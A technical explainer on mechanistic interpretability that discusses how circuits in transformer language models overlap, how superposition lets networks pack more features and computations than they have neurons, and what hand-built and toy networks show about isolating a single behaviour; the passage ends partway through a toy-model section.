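# Overlapping circuits in language models, and why a single behaviour is hard to isolate

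## Circuits, superposition and the effect of varied training data

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps to improve its predictions. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the procedures the model uses to copy a name from earlier in a sentence or make a verb agree with its subject. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover these procedures from the finished weights.

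Researchers usually explain a model's behaviour in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a computation behind some behaviour. The components behind one behaviour often serve others with no obvious relation to it, and a search for the circuit behind a single behaviour can return several different answers. One explanation is that varied training text teaches a model so many small skills that they end up sharing weights. There are rival explanations, and they differ on whether better tools could separate the circuits.

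### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. From there on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each component works by reading from this stream and adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this description. Leaving out some details of normalisation, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer as

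$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, each $\Delta_h$ is what one attention head adds, and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after all the heads have added to it. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP block, which supplies the last term, processes each position separately through many neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream.

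Because every component only adds to the vector, the final vector is the embedding plus everything the heads and MLP blocks wrote, and each component can read what any earlier one wrote. GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but about 32,500 possible connections between them. A circuit is a small subset of these components and connections.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, proposes that features correspond to directions, meaning particular combinations of neuron activations. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Polysemantic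 neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be examined individually.

### How researchers find a circuit

The basic tool is ablation, which means switching a component off to see what breaks. Researchers do this by setting the component's output to zero, replacing it with its average over a dataset, or overwriting it with the value it takes on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) relays the argument that the last method is preferable because zeros and averages can push the network into states that no real input would produce, so the resulting damage may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

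Overwriting a component with its value from another input is also called patching, and it takes three runs. The researcher records all activations on a clean prompt, runs a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, then repeats one of the two runs with a single component's activation taken from the other. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Putting a clean value into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it.

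Noising and denoising can identify different parts of the same circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows this with a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The embeddings of the two words and one attention head feed a neuron in the next layer, and that neuron produces the answer. Noising identifies the embeddings, the head and the neuron, because corrupting any one of them breaks the answer. Denoising misses most of the circuit. It identifies only the neuron, because restoring the neuron's output restores the answer, while restoring only the head or only the embeddings doesn't give the neuron all the input it needs.

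To find a whole circuit, one can start at the output, test each incoming connection by patching, keep the ones that matter, and repeat the procedure on the components those connections come from. The program ACDC automates this search. The resulting circuit depends on the threshold for keeping a connection, the kind of ablation and the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task.

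A stricter test of sufficiency runs the circuit alone, with everything outside it switched off. In this test, many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component rather than only those the search chose. Makou and colleagues found that this can inflate a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, or runs more computations than it has neurons. For example, a two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, so a network that stores three features in it cannot give each one a direction at right angles to the others. Superposition leads to interference, the error that one feature or circuit causes in another because the two share neurons or directions.

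Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give an example small enough to check by hand. Take three directions of length 1, at 120° to one another:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The network stores a set of active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. The dot product of any two of these directions is −1/2, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength.

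| Active features (strength 1) | Stored vector | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference and that feature is recovered exactly. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors sum to zero, which is also the result when no features are active, so no reading method could distinguish the two cases.

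Whether sharing dimensions reduces error depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability $p$. The expected squared error of the shared scheme is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Giving two features a dimension each and always reading the third as absent has an expected squared error of $p$. When each feature is present 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to about 0.00015, a factor of about 66. Sharing no longer reduces the error once each feature is present about 46% of the time.

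In $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another much less than the three above.

### From shared neurons to a simulated larger network

Olah and colleagues arrived at the idea of superposition by following a car detector through InceptionV1. In one layer they found a neuron that detected cars by their windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, where they expected another dedicated car neuron, the car feature was spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Because the network already had a clean car neuron before this mixing, difficulty in telling cars from dogs would not explain it. They hypothesised that networks use the same neurons for several circuits to save neurons for other work, and that this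 does little harm "as long as cars and dogs don't co-occur". The evidence was a single circuit in an image model, and they presented the essay's main claims as speculative.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalised the hypothesis by proposing that a trained network noisily simulates a larger, sparser one. In the imagined larger network, every feature has its own neuron and every circuit has its own connections. The real network represents all of these with fewer neurons, so they interfere with one another. If they are right, the separate circuits that researchers hope to find do exist, but examining the real network's neurons one by one is the wrong way to find them.

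They also described the trade-off that governs the squeezing. For a simple network without a nonlinearity, the training loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $I_i$ is how much that feature matters for the loss. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second grows as their directions overlap. Without a nonlinearity, the second always wins and superposition never pays. Adding a ReLU makes some of the interference free, as in the first row of the table, and sparse features rarely meet the rest of it.

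Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them. Shi and colleagues review results in which the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of weights limits how many computations a network can implement, for the families of tasks that theorists have analysed.

### Why varied text should encourage sharing

A model that trains on a broad sample of text can lower its loss in an enormous number of ways. It helps to know German word endings, the names of Harry Potter characters, the layout of a bibliography and the rules for closing brackets in code. Hardly any of this is relevant to a given sentence. (The quantization model of scaling makes a formal theory out of this picture of many discrete skills, each useful on a small share of the text.)

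If two circuits each help on one text in a thousand, and the needs for them arise independently, both are needed on one text in a million. Sharing neurons makes room for the second circuit, which helps once per thousand texts, while the two interfere only once per million. Some real skills coincide even less often than independence would predict, since German and French, for example, rarely appear in the same passage. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference, and features that always occurred together ended up at right angles when there was room. By this argument, the circuits that share neurons in a language model should be mostly unrelated.

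Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, roughly measured how sparse a real model is by training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Their dictionaries held about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token, which is less than 0.03% of the smallest dictionary. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because autoencoder training penalises active features and so favours sparse answers, and because the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Still, the result fits the premise that processing each piece of text uses only a tiny part of what the model can represent.

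A network that learns only one task, such as adding two numbers, benefits much less from having its parts share neurons. Every input requires the same computation, so the parts are active together nearly all the time, and any two that shared a neuron would interfere on almost every example. The network also doesn't have many other skills to fit into the same neurons.

To test the role of sparsity directly, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 separate inputs. One absolute value takes two neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, so dedicated circuits would fit only 20 inputs. When every input was nonzero on every example, each neuron served a single input. When each input was nonzero on 10% of examples, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. The task and the number of neurons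 stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence for the argument, though the inputs were independent random numbers and the skills in a language model are not independent. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons can also form without this pressure. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with more than enough neurons for their features. In these networks, random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and the features stayed there through training. A polysemantic neuron in a language model is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the model lacked room to represent its features separately.

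### Two kinds of overlap

Discussions of overlap often run together two observations that need separate evidence.

A single component can serve many behaviours. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating the attention heads and MLP blocks in one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. The argument from varied training data concerns this sharing of components.

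The second is that one behaviour has several circuits. Chen and colleagues studied indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty on every connection the first circuit used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each circuit, run alone with all other connections set to zero, scored the right name above the wrong one on 100% of examples.

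Earlier work on the same task found a similar effect in backup heads, which stay mostly inactive until someone ablates the heads that normally do the job. Chen and colleagues argue that their result is different because both circuits work without any such trigger. However, when they kept everything *except* the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The first circuit therefore looks both sufficient and necessary by the usual tests, yet a nearly separate circuit can also perform the task in isolation. The rest of the network, once cut off from the first circuit, may interfere with the second. Alternatively, a search over some 32,500 connections may be able to assemble circuits that work in isolation but play little part in the intact model.

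Makou and colleagues also question whether different connections mean different computations. They used a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches under the same conditions. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search picks somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable routes. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules, and the tests found two mechanisms in those models.

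I doubt varied data is the whole cause of this second kind of overlap. Makou and colleagues cite an exhaustive search of toy models by Méloux and colleagues, which also found several valid circuits for one behaviour, even though toy models don't have to compress the huge range of skills that internet text demands.

### Three explanations, and what each predicts

Removing a component to study one behaviour may also damage other behaviours. Specificity is the degree to which removing a behaviour's circuit damages that behaviour more than others. Poor specificity has at least three possible explanations.

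One is compression, meaning that training has packed unrelated computations into the same weights. Removing a neuron should then harm a mix of unrelated behaviours, most of them only partially, because each feature is spread over several neurons. In the example of three features in two dimensions, deleting the second coordinate leaves feature 1 at 1. But when feature 2 is active alone, features 2 and 3 now both read 1/4, so the two are indistinguishable. Deleting a feature's own direction does less damage to the others. Deleting $w_1$ removes feature 1 and lowers the other two, each active alone, from 1 to 3/4. The loss is the square of the overlap between the directions, so an overlap of 0.1 would reduce the reading by only 1%. If compression is the cause, specificity should improve a great deal once researchers find the right directions, though a little damage would remain whichever directions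 they chose.

A second explanation is reuse, since different behaviours may need the same step. For example, a model that has learned to copy an earlier token can use that ability in code, dialogue and lists of names. Varied data should encourage reuse too, since more skills mean more steps in common. Removing the shared part should harm all the behaviours that need it, and those behaviours should be related in a way researchers can state in advance. Using finer units will not separate the behaviours at this step, because they share a single computation. Unlike a neuron that is polysemantic because of compression, the shared part should do the same job each time, so patching its activation from one task into another should often work.

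The choice of units may also make behaviours hard to isolate. An MLP block holds thousands of neurons, so switching off the whole block will make two behaviours fail even if they use entirely different neurons. In that case, specificity should rise sharply when the researcher moves to smaller units. Smaller units can also be badly chosen. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles, rotated by 45° so that both neurons respond to both features. Deleting either neuron halves the reading of each feature, which looks just like superposition, but the features' directions do not overlap, and removing one direction leaves the other feature intact.

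A single ablation cannot distinguish between the three explanations, since they all predict collateral damage when a large component is removed. Useful experiments ablate units of several sizes and along several directions, and measure the damage to both related and unrelated behaviours. More than one explanation can also apply to the same component. An MLP block, for example, might contain some neurons that take part in several unrelated circuits and others that do one general job for dozens of tasks.

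## A hand-built network that runs thousands of circuits in shared neurons

No one has a complete list of the circuits inside a trained language model, so it is hard to check whether an ablation removed one circuit or parts of many. In a hand-built network, the builder chooses the circuits and sets the weights, and can then calculate the effect of any ablation. The circuits are also unrelated by design and share neurons only because there are too few to give each circuit its own, so the network shows the effects of compression alone.

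In 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel worked on compressing many small neural networks into one. Their first error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where errors grew much faster than they had estimated. A corrected construction with a different rule for sharing neurons followed in 2025. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a related toy network, lists the 2024 work among its predecessors.

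### How the circuits share neurons

Start with $T$ small circuits. Each is a stack of MLP layers, with no attention heads and no residual stream, and each layer has $d$ neurons. Circuit $t$ computes

$$a_t^l = \text{ReLU}(w_t^l\, a_t^{l-1})$$

where $a_t^l$ holds its $d$ activations at layer $l$ and $w_t^l$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of weights. The large network has the same number of layers and $D$ neurons in each. $D$ is smaller than $Td$, so the circuits can't all have neurons of their own. On any input at most $z$ circuits are active, and the activations of the rest are zero.

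The construction divides each layer of the large network into $d$ blocks of $D/d$ neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. This prevents neurons from the same circuit, which tend to be active together, from sharing a neuron in the large network. Each circuit neuron has $S$ copies within its block. A circuit uses the same $S$ positions in every block, and any two circuits can share at most one position.

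Spacing each circuit's neurons evenly is enough to enforce this rule. One circuit might take positions 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35, and another 0, 11, 22, 33, 44 and 55. These two share only position 0, and a suitable set of step sizes, based on prime factors, guarantees that no two circuits share more than one position. The builder also reshuffles the positions at each layer, so circuits that share a neuron in one layer usually don't share one in the next.

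The embedding matrix $E_t^l$ writes circuit $t$'s values onto the network. It has $D$ rows and $d$ columns, with a 1 wherever a network neuron holds a copy of a circuit neuron and 0 elsewhere. The unembedding matrix $U_t^l = \frac{1}{S}(E_t^l)^\top$ reads the values back by averaging the $S$ copies of each circuit neuron. Writing a circuit's values and then reading them back recovers them exactly, since $U_t^l E_t^l$ is the identity. When circuit $t$ reads what circuit $u$ wrote, the result is zero if the two share no position and $1/S$ of $u$'s values if they share one.

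The weights of the large network are a sum over all the circuits:

$$W^l = \sum_{t} E_t^l\, w_t^l\, U_t^{l-1} \qquad (l \geq 2)$$

Each term, read from right to left, averages a circuit's copies in the previous layer, applies the circuit's own weights, and writes the result onto that circuit's neurons in the next layer.

Suppose the network has 4,096 neurons per layer and has to run 2,000 circuits, with at most 2 active at once. Each circuit is 8 neurons wide, and each of those neurons has 6 copies.

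| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that would fit with separate neurons | $D/d$ | 512 |
| Circuits served by each network neuron | $TSd/D$ | 23 |
| Chance that two given circuits share a position | about $S^2d/D$ | 7% |
| Typical leak into an inactive circuit | $\sqrt{zd/D}$ | 0.06 |
| Typical error in an active circuit, layer 2 | $\sqrt{zTd^2/D^2}$ | 0.12 |
| Worst-case error in an active circuit, layer 2 | $\sqrt{z^2\,T\ln T\,d^2/D^2}$ | 0.48 |

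The errors are fractions of the size of a circuit's signal, and the formulas omit constant factors. The spacing rule allows about 2,190 circuits at these sizes, so 2,000 is feasible.

Many circuits share each neuron, but few weights are shared, because a weight connects two particular neurons and a circuit contributes to it only if it uses both. In the example, about three-quarters of the weights are zero, and only about 3% receive contributions from more than one circuit.

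### Three sources of error

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the difference between what circuit $t$ reads from the large network and what it would compute alone. Leaving out the layer indices, and writing $a$ and $\varepsilon$ on the right-hand side for values from the previous layer, the error is

$$\varepsilon_t^{\text{new}} = U_t R \sum_{u \neq t} E_u w_u a_u \;+\; U_t R \sum_{u} E_u w_u \varepsilon_u \;+\; U_t (R - R_t) E_t w_t a_t$$

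$R$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that the ReLU leaves on and a 0 for every neuron it turns off. $R_t$ is the corresponding matrix when circuit $t$ runs alone.

The first sum is the overlap error. An active circuit writes correct values onto its neurons, and the circuits that share those neurons pick up a sixth of them. The second is the propagation error, made up of errors from the previous layer that pass through the weights. The last term, which covers neurons that interference has pushed to the wrong side of zero, is negligible and sometimes slightly reduces the total.

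The propagation error is the largest of the three, and we can estimate it by counting. Each of the two active circuits shares a position with about 135 others, so about 270 inactive circuits each pick up a sixth of an unrelated signal. In the next layer, each of them multiplies this by its own weights and writes out the result. About 7% of them, or 18 or 19 circuits, now share a position with any given active circuit. The active circuit averages over six copies, so each of these contributes a sixth of a sixth, or 1/36. If their directions are unrelated, the contributions add up like random steps, to $\sqrt{18.5}/36$, or about 0.12. The same argument gives $\sqrt{zT}\,d/D$ in general. $S$ cancels out because extra copies make each contribution smaller but also more frequent.

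This error can't appear in layer 1, because no circuit has yet received a corrupted value. The builder decides how the inputs enter the network and can apply each circuit's first weights in advance, which leaves only the overlap error. A toy network with a single hidden layer therefore won't show the main difficulty of running circuits in superposition.

From layer 2 onward, the ReLU limits the error because it outputs zero for any negative input. The construction requires that a small disturbance to an inactive circuit's inputs leave its neurons at or below zero before the ReLU, and so at exactly zero after it. In practice, this means giving each circuit a negative bias. A network neuron that serves only inactive circuits then outputs zero. Noise gets through only the neurons that an active circuit has turned on, and in the example the two active circuits use at most 96 of the 4,096 neurons.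 Without this filter, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer, which in the example is a factor of 2 per layer, or roughly 900 over ten layers. With the filter, errors in inactive circuits don't accumulate, and those in active circuits grow only with the square root of depth, from 0.12 in layer 2 to about 0.37 in layer 10.

### How many circuits fit

For the network to work on average, $zTd^2/D^2$ must be small. For it to work every time, the worst error matters, and the largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations. There are $\binom{T}{z}$ ways to choose the active circuits, and each choice gives $z$ chances of failure, so $\ln n$ is roughly $z \ln T$. The worst-case error is then about $\sqrt{z^2\,T \ln T\,d^2/D^2}$, apart from a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Keeping it below the size of the signal limits the number of circuits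 to

$$T_{\max} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors. In the example, restoring the factor of $\sqrt{2}$ raises the worst case from 0.48 to 0.68, so 2,000 circuits fit, but not comfortably. Even without that factor, the error would equal the signal at about 7,400 circuits.

A layer can hold far more features if no later layer has to compute with them. The number of $d$-dimensional features it can hold then grows like $e^{D/(8zd)}/d$, which is about ten trillion for the example. Doubling the network's width would quadruple its capacity for computation and roughly square the leading factor in its storage capacity. The gap arises because an absent feature adds nothing to the activations, whereas an inactive circuit's weights stay in $W$ and act on whatever noise reaches them.

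Information theory also limits how many circuits the large network can compute. If the circuits are independent, each of their weights takes some information to specify, and the large network's weights must hold all of it. They can therefore hold at most about $D^2/d^2$ circuits, or 262,144 in the example.

Because of the $z^2$ in the formula, packing fits more circuits than giving each one its own neurons only if few circuits are active at once. $D^2/(z^2d^2)$ must exceed $D/d$, so the number of active circuits, $z$, must be less than $\sqrt{D/d}$. In the example this limit is about 22, and logarithms and constants lower it further. Templeton and colleagues found an average of fewer than 300 active features per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, which could still be many more than 22. Features aren't circuits, and a large commercial model may be much wider than 4,096 neurons, but it is far from obvious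 that real models are sparse enough for this kind of packing to help.

### Deleting one circuit

If a researcher sets all 48 neurons of one circuit to zero in a single layer, that circuit stops working. About 135 of the other 1,999 circuits share a position with it, and each loses one of its six copies of every value, so its signal falls by a sixth. The remaining 93% are not directly affected.

The total damage to other circuits is equivalent to losing about 22 whole circuits, when the researcher meant to remove only one. Yet the damage would be easy to miss, because a researcher who checked five other behaviours, each produced by one circuit, would have a 71% chance of choosing five that the deletion didn't affect. Deleting the circuit in six layers makes the damage easier to find, because the reshuffling means it shares neurons with different circuits in each layer. About a third of the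 other circuits would then lose part of their signal in at least one layer.

Finer interventions do better. Instead of zeroing whole neurons, the researcher could remove only the directions along which the circuit writes. Two circuits that share a position have directions with an overlap of 1/6, so each neighbour would lose only the square of that, 1/36 of its signal or 2.8%, rather than 17%. Better still, the researcher could subtract the circuit's own term, $E_u w_u U_u$, from the weights. This removes the circuit completely, damages no other, and even takes away a little noise. (Methods that split a trained model's weights into separate parts try to find such terms without knowing them in advance.)

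So the circuits in this network are separable, and they look entangled only when viewed neuron by neuron. Poor specificity at the level of neurons would be weak evidence about whether better units exist.

### What the construction assumes

The sparsity assumption is the one most likely to fail in a language model, but the calculation makes others. It assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, so that their errors partly cancel instead of adding up systematically. Circuits that do similar things violate this assumption. A network could reuse machinery across such circuits, but it would have to manage their correlated errors. The calculation also assumes that the same circuits are active from the first layer to the last. In a language model, the circuits needed in later layers presumably depend on what earlier layers computed.

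A tentative prediction from the construction is that each circuit should use only a small fraction of a layer's neurons (1.2% in the example). Any neuron that lets signal through also lets noise through, so a circuit spread over most of the layer would collect noise from nearly the whole layer. It is hard to see how an MLP could avoid this, though other parts of a transformer, such as normalisation, might help.

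About 20% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active on a typical token, far more than in the example. A network with many active neurons could still suppress noise, because two neurons can make a flat region together. The function $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ is flat below 0, where both neurons are off, and flat again above 1, where both are on.

### A hand-coded test with rotations

A later project wrote out the weights of such a network and ran it. Each small circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector $x$ by its own fixed angle $\theta$, once per layer. Plain rotations don't meet the requirements, because a small error going in comes out as an equally small error, with no flat region to absorb it. The circuits therefore rotated their vectors only when an on-indicator $\alpha$ was 1:

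$$x' = \text{ReLU}(\text{Rot}_\theta\, x + 2\alpha - 1) - \alpha$$

The scalar terms in the formula apply to both coordinates. When $\alpha = 1$, the ReLU receives the rotated vector plus 1, which has no negative coordinates, so the formula returns the rotated vector. When $\alpha$ and $x$ are both near 0, the ReLU receives values close to −1 and returns 0. Two more neurons carry the indicator forward through a step function that sends anything below 1/4 to 0 and anything above 3/4 to 1. The step function needs two neurons because a single ReLU with the necessary slope would double any error at every layer.

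Each circuit had four neurons. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and ran 557 circuits, with six copies of each circuit neuron. If each circuit had been given its own neurons, only 250 circuits would have fit.

The rotation circuits broke one of the original assumptions because they all used the same mechanism for switching on and off, which made their weights correlated. The builders fixed this by splitting each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and a remainder specific to that circuit. They put the average in a shared matrix, balanced so that interference between circuits averages to zero, and used the sum of $E w U$ terms only for the remainders. The resulting network contains both reuse and compression, although its builders set out only to compress.

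It worked, but only for a few layers. An error of 1 in the rotated vector is no better than always guessing zero. With up to three circuits active, the average circuit stayed below that error for the first three of five rotations, and for four when only one circuit was active. Requiring every circuit to work was much harder:

- With one circuit active, all 557 beat the baseline for two rotations.
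- With two active, they all did so for only one.
- With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

The theory predicts that the mean squared error grows in proportion to depth, and its predictions were good while errors stayed small. The failures arose in later layers, where noise became large enough to turn on neurons that should have been off, and those neurons let through more noise, which turned on still more neurons. This feedback began with the on-indicators of inactive circuits, where an error above 1/4 gets past the step function.

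The theory held as long as $Td^2/D^2$ stayed below about 0.004. For a network of this size, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. Sharing fits more circuits than separate allocation in wider networks, because this limit grows with the square of $D/d$, while the number that fit separately grows only in proportion to $D/d$. If the same threshold applied to the earlier example, it would allow about 1,050 circuits, twice the 512 that fit separately but about half the 2,000 that the asymptotic formula seemed to allow. The threshold comes from one kind of circuit, so it is only a rough guide. Adding error-correcting layers would reduce errors in the on-indicators, which should be 0 or 1, but not in the angles, which can take any value.

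If independent circuits need this much capacity, it is puzzling that language models memorise so much. Much of what they memorise may not be independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" end in the same word, so a model could handle both with one set of neurons that detects many contexts calling for "Paris". A researcher would then find a component that serves many facts because the model reuses it, even though the facts look like separate items that each take up capacity. This is speculation, but the rotation experiment gives some reason to take it seriously.

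### Logic gates in superposition

Earlier theoretical work used logic gates instead of arbitrary small networks. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a network that must compute the AND of every pair among $m$ features, each either 0 or 1, when only a few are 1 at a time. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With this method, a thousand features would need 499,500 neurons.

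In their construction, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages all the neurons connected to both. If only one of the two is active, some of these neurons may still fire because of a third feature, but few neurons connect to all three, so the average stays near zero. When the input features are themselves in superposition, this takes a number of neurons proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, up to logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. For the simpler version where each feature has its own input, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic term alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

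For deep circuits, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers of gates with layers that correct errors. Correction is possible because the values are Boolean, so a layer can push 0.1 back to 0 and 0.9 back to 1. With this design, a network of width $D$ can emulate a Boolean circuit of width about $D^{1.5}$, at any depth polynomial in the circuit's width, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. The construction for independent circuits reaches about $D^2$, but its errors keep growing with depth.

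The two theories also have different implications for individual neurons. Hänni and colleagues expect that a network making heavy use of superposition will have few sparse features confined to one or even a few neurons. In the other construction, each circuit uses a small fraction of the layer. Both can be true, since 48 neurons out of 4,096 are a small fraction but more than a few. Someone looking for a circuit would still search differently depending on whether they expected it to occupy dozens of neurons or much of the layer.

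Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. So if a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can detect a combination of features, that doesn't show that the model computes the combination for any purpose. Only an intervention can show that later layers use it.

### A limit on any construction

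Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a lower bound on the size of such a network by counting the bits its weights must hold. Suppose one architecture must be able to rearrange 1,000 features into any order, depending on its weights. There are $1000!$ orders, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2(1000!)$ bits, about 8,530. At one bit per weight, a single square weight matrix needs at least 93 neurons on each side. For $m'$ pairwise ANDs in a specified order, the same reasoning requires on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits, and therefore at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons for a fixed number of layers and bits per weight. A network with $n$ neurons per layer can therefore compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ such ANDs. The bound still holds if the network makes mistakes on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction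 is below one half.

Adler and Shavit also build a network that comes close to this limit, with about $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$ neurons. For inputs that take part in few outputs, they assign each output a random set of neurons, called its code, that both of its inputs write to. The network applies a bias and a ReLU, averages over the code, and rounds away the remaining interference. This is much like the copies and averages of $E$ and $U$, except that rounding makes the answers exact, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. The guarantee covers inputs with at most two active features. Allowing $v$ active features multiplies the required network size by about $v\,2^v \log m$. At $v = 20$, $v\,2^v$ alone is about 21 million.

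The lower bound applies to architectures that must be able to compute any list of ANDs. Hänni and colleagues compute about $m^2/2$ ANDs with only about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the bound, because "all pairs" is a single fixed task, so the weights don't need to specify which ANDs to compute. I think a language model is closer to the architectures the bound covers, because its training data determines a long and fairly arbitrary list of things to compute, but much of that list has structure that a model could exploit.

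These limits depend on which resource and which kind of error one measures. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give every AND gate its own output neuron and ask only how wide the shared input vector must be. For $k$ active features out of $m$, when $k$ is very small compared with $m$, they find sharp thresholds between $2k \log m$ and $16k \log m$. Requiring the expected number of errors to vanish takes more width than requiring every output to be correct with high probability, because the gates read the same features and a rare input can make many of them fail at once. Interference in a shared network can also come in bursts, which an average error rate would hide.

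There is some evidence that trained models correct errors as these theories require. Hänni and colleagues cite work on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to the activations barely altered the output, though they consider this weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that suggest large language models correct errors in specific features. But error correction would be useful to any model with internal noise, so it doesn't by itself show that circuits share neurons as they do in the hand-built networks.

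## Whether training finds this packing in small networks

Training might never arrive at weights like those of the hand-built networks. To test this, several researchers have trained small networks to compute more nonlinear functions than they have neurons. Most of this work uses one toy model, and what the model learns depends heavily on how the loss scores its errors.

### One hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

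*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the toy model to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. The model takes 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For every input $x_i$ it must output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. One layer of 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its output back, and the transpose of the random matrix then maps the stream to the 100 outputs. Training minimises the mean squared error.

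The stream already carries $x_i$, so the neurons only have to add $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$. One neuron can compute this for one input. The naive solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is active, it is positive half the time, and the average of $x^2$ between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the expected squared error is 1/6. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the error is 0.0833.

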